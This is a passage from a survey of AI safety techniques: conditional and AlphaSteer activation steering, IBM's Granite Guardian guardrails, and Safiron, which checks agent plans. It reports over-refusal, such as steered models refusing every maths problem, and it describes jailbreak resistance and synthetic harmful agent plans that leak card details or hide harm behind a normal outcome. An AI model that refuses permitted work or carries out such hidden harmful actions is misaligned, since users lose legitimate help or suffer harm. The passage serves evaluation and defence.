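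Conditions can be joined with "or". Under the rule "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse", $f$ is 1 when either similarity passes its own threshold. Each check can use the layer that best separates its subject from other prompts. Llama 3.1 already refused many prompts about crime and hate speech. The team added refusal of legal and health questions, and the model still answered ordinary ones. However, errors can add up, so two conditions that each wrongly catch 3% of ordinary prompts can together catch up to 6%.

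Reversing the comparison restricts a model to one subject. A health assistant needs only one condition vector, for health, and the rule "if the prompt is not about health, refuse". In the numerical example, the model would now answer the prompt with $h = (3, 4)$ and refuse the one with $h = (1, 4)$. Because the rule covers everything outside the chosen subject, it also worked on four kinds of prompt absent from the training data, including gambling and financial advice. In most categories it worked better than instructing the model to stay on its subject.

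Conditional steering was less effective at restricting a model to one subject when that subject resembled the others. Restricting a model to legal opinions, a far more likely use than restricting it to hate speech, blocked other prompts less reliably because the hate speech prompts were further in meaning from the rest.

Steering can also weaken refusal, and the team found that rules which do this can interfere with rules that add it.

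### Tuning

Lee and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for detecting harm in Zephyr. The grid search finds a threshold automatically once someone has chosen a sensible range. The team had to search by hand for the behaviour vector's strength and layers, and chose strengths from 1.1 for Zephyr to 26 for Danube.

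Anyone who uses the method on a new model has to repeat this work. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of a rival method that edits weights, used the official code for conditional steering and still searched up to 15 layers of each model for the best condition. If conditional steering does poorly in a later comparison, the cause may be the method itself or the way a rival team tuned it.

### AlphaSteer

The most direct challenge came from Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, who objected that a hand-built threshold has no theoretical basis. They replaced both the threshold and the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ learned from examples:

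$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. The matrix should turn the hidden states of harmless prompts into roughly zero, so that nothing changes, and those of harmful prompts into a refusal vector $r$.

To get the first property, the method finds the directions in which harmless hidden states have almost no component (their null space) and lets $\Delta$ respond only to those. It gets the second property by regression on harmful examples. Suppose all harmless hidden states have the form $(k, 0)$, so the matrix must ignore the first number. If a harmful prompt has the hidden state (3, 4), the matrix can learn to multiply the second number by $r/4$, so this prompt receives exactly $r$ and every harmless one receives zero. A prompt at (3, 2) receives half of $r$, whereas conditional steering would apply either the whole vector or none of it.

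Sheng and colleagues compared the methods on seven kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also measured accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

| Model | Method | Jailbreaks resisted, average | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0% | 81% | 45% |
| | Conditional steering | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 84% | 46% |
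| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 20.6% | 96% | 67% |
| | Conditional steering | 67.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7% | 79% | 44% |
| | Conditional steering | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79% | 43% |

With conditional steering, the models scored zero on mathematics because the condition classified the problems as harmful and the models refused them. Yet with the same settings, Llama answered 90.0% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 92.4% without steering. One possible reason is that the condition had learned to recognise ordinary instructions and classified anything unlike them as harmful.

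### Independent comparisons

A score as extreme as zero may reflect poor tuning, and a later study suggests that the failure isn't inherent in the method. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tuned several steering methods with the same procedure. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, they built 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. This is a much harder test of selectivity than the Alpaca prompts. They also measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

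| Model | Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | Change on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Conditional steering | 82.5% | 82.4% | −3.44 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | −4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Conditional steering | 67.5% | 91.4% | −1.16 |
| | AlphaSteer | 73.2% | 95.8% | −10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conditional steering | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
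| | AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Conditional steering | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |
| | AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 |

AlphaSteer was better on every model at telling harmful prompts from similar harmless ones. It also did more damage to general knowledge on every model, which doesn't fit well with Sheng and colleagues' finding that it left general ability almost untouched. Conditional steering barely affected Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score, although Sheng and colleagues had found that the model solved no mathematics problems when steered this way. The tests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the results depend heavily on where the threshold is set.

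The results also qualify the original claim that conditional steering is selective. Models with conditional steering refused between 9% and 29% of the harmless prompts, while no unsteered model refused more than 3%. Conditional steering was still far more selective than ordinary steering, with which models refused between 33% and 72%.

Two other studies found that the condition can trigger too often or too rarely. Siu and colleagues added a similar condition to five steering methods, which reduced side effects for most goals with little or no loss of effectiveness. When the goal was to reduce bias, however, the condition triggered too often, because the questions about bias resembled the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reported the opposite problem when the method was used to reduce toxic language in Gemma 2 2B. The condition seldom triggered,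 so toxicity hardly fell, and increasing the steering strength had no effect on prompts that were never steered. Results were better on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than on one with 1.5 billion, perhaps because larger models separate the relevant prompts more clearly.

If so, the method may work better on today's models than on those Lee and colleagues used, which date from 2024 or earlier and had at most 32 billion parameters. The later comparisons mostly used models with under 10 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how AlphaSteer would work on larger models or on those trained to reason at length. Every form of steering requires access to a model's hidden states, so a company that uses a model only through its provider's interface can't steer it this way.

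## Granite Guardian and the detection of risky prompts and answers

A guardrail model avoids this limitation of steering because it works on text alone. It checks a prompt before the main model reads it, or an answer before the user sees it. A company can therefore use one to check a model whose weights it cannot access, though it must run a second model to do so.

Granite Guardian is IBM's family of guardrail models, which anyone can download. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, described version 3.0. In both prompts and answers, it looks for social bias, profanity, sexual content, violence, unethical behaviour, and a general category of harm that takes in all of these. In prompts it also looks for jailbreak attempts. Most earlier guardrails stopped there, and separate models checked whether answers were faithful to their sources. Granite Guardian does both jobs,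 with three checks for RAG. Suppose a user asks when Andy Warhol's film *Eat* was first shown:

- Context relevance fails if the system has fetched a document about some other film.
- Groundedness fails if the document gives July 1964 and the answer gives December 1922, which is the birth date of someone else the document mentions.
- Answer relevance fails if the answer is only that the film lasts 45 minutes.

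Padhi is the first of 23 authors and one of four corresponding authors, but the paper credits him and four others, Manish Nagireddy, Giandomenico Cornacchia, Subhajit Chaudhury and Tejaswini Pedapati, with equal contributions. The conference version, *Granite Guardian* (2025), also lists him first. It appeared in the industry track of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Prasanna Sattigeri led the project, according to IBM Research's article *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, which covers versions up to 3.2 and quotes Padhi as a member of the team. IBM's announcement of the latest version, 4.1, names nobody who worked on it, so Padhi's part in it is unconfirmed.

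### A detector that confused quoting with endorsing

Some of the ideas behind Granite Guardian came from a smaller project a few months earlier. In *When in Doubt, Cascade*, Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT to detect social bias. Padhi was the third of four authors. Biased text often lacks the kind of offensive words that the 2018 rewriting system replaced, so the detector had to learn from whole sentences.

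The detector raised far too many false alarms because it confused mentioning a stereotype with using one. "Old people can't learn" uses a stereotype, while "the idea that old people can't learn is a stereotype" only mentions it. Chatbots often write sentences of the second kind when they decline to agree with a prejudiced user, and the detector flagged them.

The team had Mixtral list about 50 social biases and write pairs of biased and unbiased statements for each. After removing duplicates, they had over 300,000 examples. They trained a second small model on these and placed it after the first. If the first model flags a text, the second classifies it as a use or a mention, and only a use counts as biased. They tested this "cascade" on 10,396 texts, half of them hate speech and half replies written to counter it.

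| Detector | Parameters | Harmless replies flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 110 million | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Second model alone | 110 million | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Cascade | 2 × 110 million | 32.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard | 7 billion | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 1.8% | 16.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the synthetic data. The second model alone did about as well as the cascade. Because the cascade can only withdraw flags raised by its first model, it misses at least as much hate speech as that model does. Meta's original Llama Guard beat the cascade on both measures, but the cascade is cheaper to run because it can work without a graphics processor. The more useful lesson was that a detector needs training examples of harmless text that looks harmful, and Granite Guardian's training data included many.

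### Training data

The team took only the opening prompts from conversations in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about AI answers. They had two IBM models and Mixtral write new answers, which gave 7,000 prompt-answer pairs. Three people labelled each pair independently, marking the prompt and the answer as safe or unsafe and choosing a category of risk. The annotators agreed least about jailbreaks, with an agreement score of 0.73 for prompts, compared with 0.87 for bias.

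For a second round, an early version of Granite Guardian labelled pairs that nobody had annotated, and the team sent the annotators 1,000 pairs on which the model's confidence was low. This takes fewer human labels than choosing pairs at random, because a person's label adds little when the model is already correct with high confidence. The model had labelled 400 of the chosen answers unsafe and 600 safe. But it had labelled only 409 of about 11,000 answers unsafe, so the 400 must have been nearly all of those, whatever the model's confidence.

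The team filled the gaps with synthetic data. They used Mixtral to generate harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as asking how to smash a ball in tennis, and harmful prompts covering 13 kinds of misuse, from leaks of private information to fraud. They then produced disguised versions of the harmful prompts, using known types of jailbreak and automated attack methods, to train Granite Guardian to recognise the intent behind them. People labelled about 2,000 of the synthetic pairs.

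The RAG examples started from public datasets of questions with documents and correct answers. A model generated three faulty variants: an answer that is in the document but doesn't address the question, a plausible but wrong answer, and a question that can't be answered from the document.

The team used this data to fine-tune the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Granite 3.0, IBM's general language model. Each training example contains the text to check, a definition of one risk, and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". Because the definition is part of the input, a company can write its own, although Padhi and colleagues warn that it has to test the result. Fine-tuning worked better on versions already trained to follow instructions than on the raw ones. The team guesses that safety training had already taught those versions to separate acceptable from unacceptable text.

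### Turning "Yes" into a probability

A bare "Yes" or "No" doesn't let a company choose how cautious to be, so Granite Guardian also gives a probability of risk. Other guardrails commonly compare the probabilities of two exact next tokens, one for each label. Granite Guardian takes the 20 most likely tokens and adds up all the variants of each answer, ignoring capitals and spaces:

$$P(\text{risk}) = \frac{\sum P(\text{variants of "Yes"})}{\sum P(\text{variants of "Yes"}) + \sum P(\text{variants of "No"})}$$

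Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.20 and "No" 0.30. Counting both spellings of yes gives a risk of 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. Counting only the exact "Yes" and "No" would give 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57. A company that blocks everything above 0.6 would block this prompt only under the first method.

The label can conflict with the probability of risk because the label is the first token the model produces. If "No" has a probability of 0.35, "Yes" 0.30 and "yes" 0.15, the label is "No" but the probability of risk is 0.45 / 0.80, or 0.56.

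### The results of December 2024

Padhi and colleagues compared the models with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma on a pool of public test sets. One of their measures was AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

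| Model | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.627 | 0.852 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.295 | 0.849 |

The 8B model had the best AUC and F1 score of the nine models tested. It achieved this by catching more of the risky content, but a larger share of what it flagged was harmless than for the competing models in the table. The 2B model was much weaker, with a lower AUC than any version of Llama Guard.

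The comparison was unfair to ShieldGemma, which checks text against one policy at a time. The team gave it only the policy on dangerous content, but the test also counted hate speech, sexual content and everything else that the original datasets marked as unsafe. This partly explains ShieldGemma's very low recall.

Granite Guardian's lead over Llama Guard also shrinks at low false-alarm rates, which matter most in practice. When each model's threshold was set to flag 10% of harmless items, Granite Guardian 8B caught 68% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 2 caught 66%. At 1%, Granite Guardian caught 29% and Llama Guard 3 caught 32%. About two in five test items were harmful, but real traffic is mostly harmless. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, Granite Guardian at the 10% setting would catch 68 of them and also flag 990 harmless prompts. Few companies would accept that for automatic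 blocking, though it might be good enough for selecting conversations for human review.

A shared source of prompts may also have inflated Granite Guardian's advantage. The 8B model had the highest F1 score on four of the eight datasets for which the paper gives separate scores. Three of those four (AegisSafetyTest, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF) take at least some of their prompts from HH-RLHF, the source of Granite Guardian's own human-labelled data. On AegisSafetyTest it scored 0.874, and the best Llama Guard scored 0.743. Llama Guard 3 was ahead on OpenAI's moderation data, by 0.792 to 0.745. Shared prompts can't explain the whole advantage, because the 8B model also led on the real user queries in ToxicChat (0.649 against 0.596), which have no such link to HH-RLHF.

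The 8B model had an average AUC of 0.854 for groundedness across nine datasets, second to MiniCheck, a specialist model that scored 0.873. That is a good result for a general detector, but WeCheck, a specialist model one-twentieth the size, reached 0.850. The datasets consist of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, which are similar to RAG answers but not the same. The team did not benchmark context relevance or answer relevance because there were no standard tests for them.

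All the training data was in English, and the listed annotators all lived in the United States. Padhi and colleagues also acknowledge that harm often depends on who is speaking and why, which a model can't determine from the text alone.

### GuardBench and later versions

The first outside ranking came in 2025 on GuardBench, a benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that combines 40 datasets and includes prompts in French, German, Italian and Spanish. According to IBM Research, Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, and the best model from another company scored 82%. This is better evidence than the 2024 comparison because IBM did not choose the datasets or how the rival models were run. The Granite Guardian models also did well in the other languages, although their guardrail training was only in English. Sattigeri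 credited this performance to the multilingual Granite models they are built on.

The team made version 3.2, one of the models in that ranking, by removing redundant layers from an 8B model to cut it to 5 billion parameters. IBM Research reports that this made it 1.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy. Version 3.3 followed in August 2025, according to LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*. It can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it checks a model's calls to outside tools. In one example from IBM's documentation, a user asks for 15 comments on a video, and the model sends the video's number under a name that the tool doesn't recognise. As of October 2025, Granite Guardian ranked in the top three on LLM-AggreFact, an outside leaderboard for checking claims against documents, according to the same documentation.

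IBM released version 4.1 in April 2026 as a direct replacement for 3.3, built on the newer Granite 4.1 8B. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* promotes its wider set of risk definitions. The scores in Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page on a site for running models locally, show where the work went:

| Test | Version 3.3 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General safety (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
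| Errors in tool calls (balanced accuracy) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Several custom requirements at once, IFEval (balanced accuracy) | 0.458 | 0.844 |
| Custom requirements, InfoBench with human labels (balanced accuracy) | 0.535 | 0.706 |

Custom requirements can be as simple as "all lines must start with a capital letter". Version 3.3 already accepted criteria that users wrote, but it checked such requirements only about as well as guessing would. Version 4.1 can check them, though it scores slightly lower on general safety. Based on these figures, a company that wants only a filter for harmful content has little reason to upgrade. Reasoning before the verdict barely helped version 4.1 detect unsupported claims, raising balanced accuracy from 0.760 to 0.764.

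IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still cites the GuardBench ranking when introducing version 4.1, but the models IBM Research named from that ranking were versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. IBM recommends the main models for monitoring and spot checks, and a 38-million-parameter model for detecting hateful, abusive and profane text when speed is critical. To test resistance to deliberate attacks, IBM has offered outside researchers up to $100,000 in rewards for making Granite models misbehave with Granite Guardian in place, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*.

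### Checking an agent's plan

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as email or a database. A guardrail that checks only the agent's final answer may catch a harmful action too late, since the agent may already have sent money or deleted a file. In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (October 2025), Huang, Hua and colleagues proposed checking the whole plan before the agent acts. Huang was at the University of Notre Dame, and Padhi was the sixth of 14 authors.

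Their guardrail, Safiron, checks whether the list of planned actions is risky, assigns the plan to one of eight categories, such as privacy violations or financial loss, and gives a short explanation. A separate adapter first converts plans from different agent systems into one format.

Records of real agents making harmful plans are rare, so the team generated about 20,000 examples. A model first wrote a user's request and a harmless plan. It then inserted a risk in one of four ways. Take a plan to find a flight, pay for it and email the itinerary to the user:

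- Changing one step might send the itinerary to a stranger.
- Replacing several steps in a row might copy the user's card details and then post them online.
- Abandoning the task might turn the plan, after the search, into an attempt to empty the user's account.
- A detour might do something harmful in the middle and still end by emailing the itinerary, so that the outcome looks normal.

Another model scored the examples for consistency and realism, and a filter removed the poor ones. The team fine-tuned Ministral 8B on the rest, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training favours those that score above the group's average. A correct verdict earned 1 point, or 0.5 if the plan was risky and the model named the wrong category. The ratio of risky to harmless plans mattered more than the number of examples. Changing it from 1:3 to 4:1 raised the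 share of risky plans caught by 15 to 20 percentage points, while five times as much data often added only 2 to 5.

The test set contained 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans, each approved by three reviewers.

| Model | Accuracy | Risky plans caught | Correct category, among those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | 31.8% |
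| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | 24.7% |

The paper calls the middle measure "precision", but its formula is for recall, which a model can bring to 100% by flagging every plan. GPT-5 came close to doing this, since its accuracy implies that it flagged about 95% of the harmless plans, compared with about 7% for Safiron. A program that called every plan harmless would have had an accuracy of 59.9%, hardly worse than Claude or DeepSeek.

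Safiron had a large advantage because the team made the test's risky plans with the same four methods they used for Safiron's training data. The most successful filter for that training data was also a classifier that had learned from reviewers' decisions about which test examples to keep, although Huang and colleagues describe the test set as strictly separate from training. In a smaller but more convincing trial, two experts rewrote harmless plans into harmful ones by hand for two systems of cooperating agents, with 100 plans per system, and the full guardrail was right more than 90% of the time. The team also tested Llama Guard 3 and another Meta guardrail, but not Granite Guardian. Both Meta guardrails scored below 60% on the task, which they weren't designed for.

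A check before the first action can't catch a danger that appears later, such as hostile instructions on a web page the agent opens. According to *StepGuard* (2026), which addresses this weakness, Safiron's training data label whole plans and leave out what the tools return. *StepGuard* instead trains a guardrail on individual actions, with simulated tool responses.
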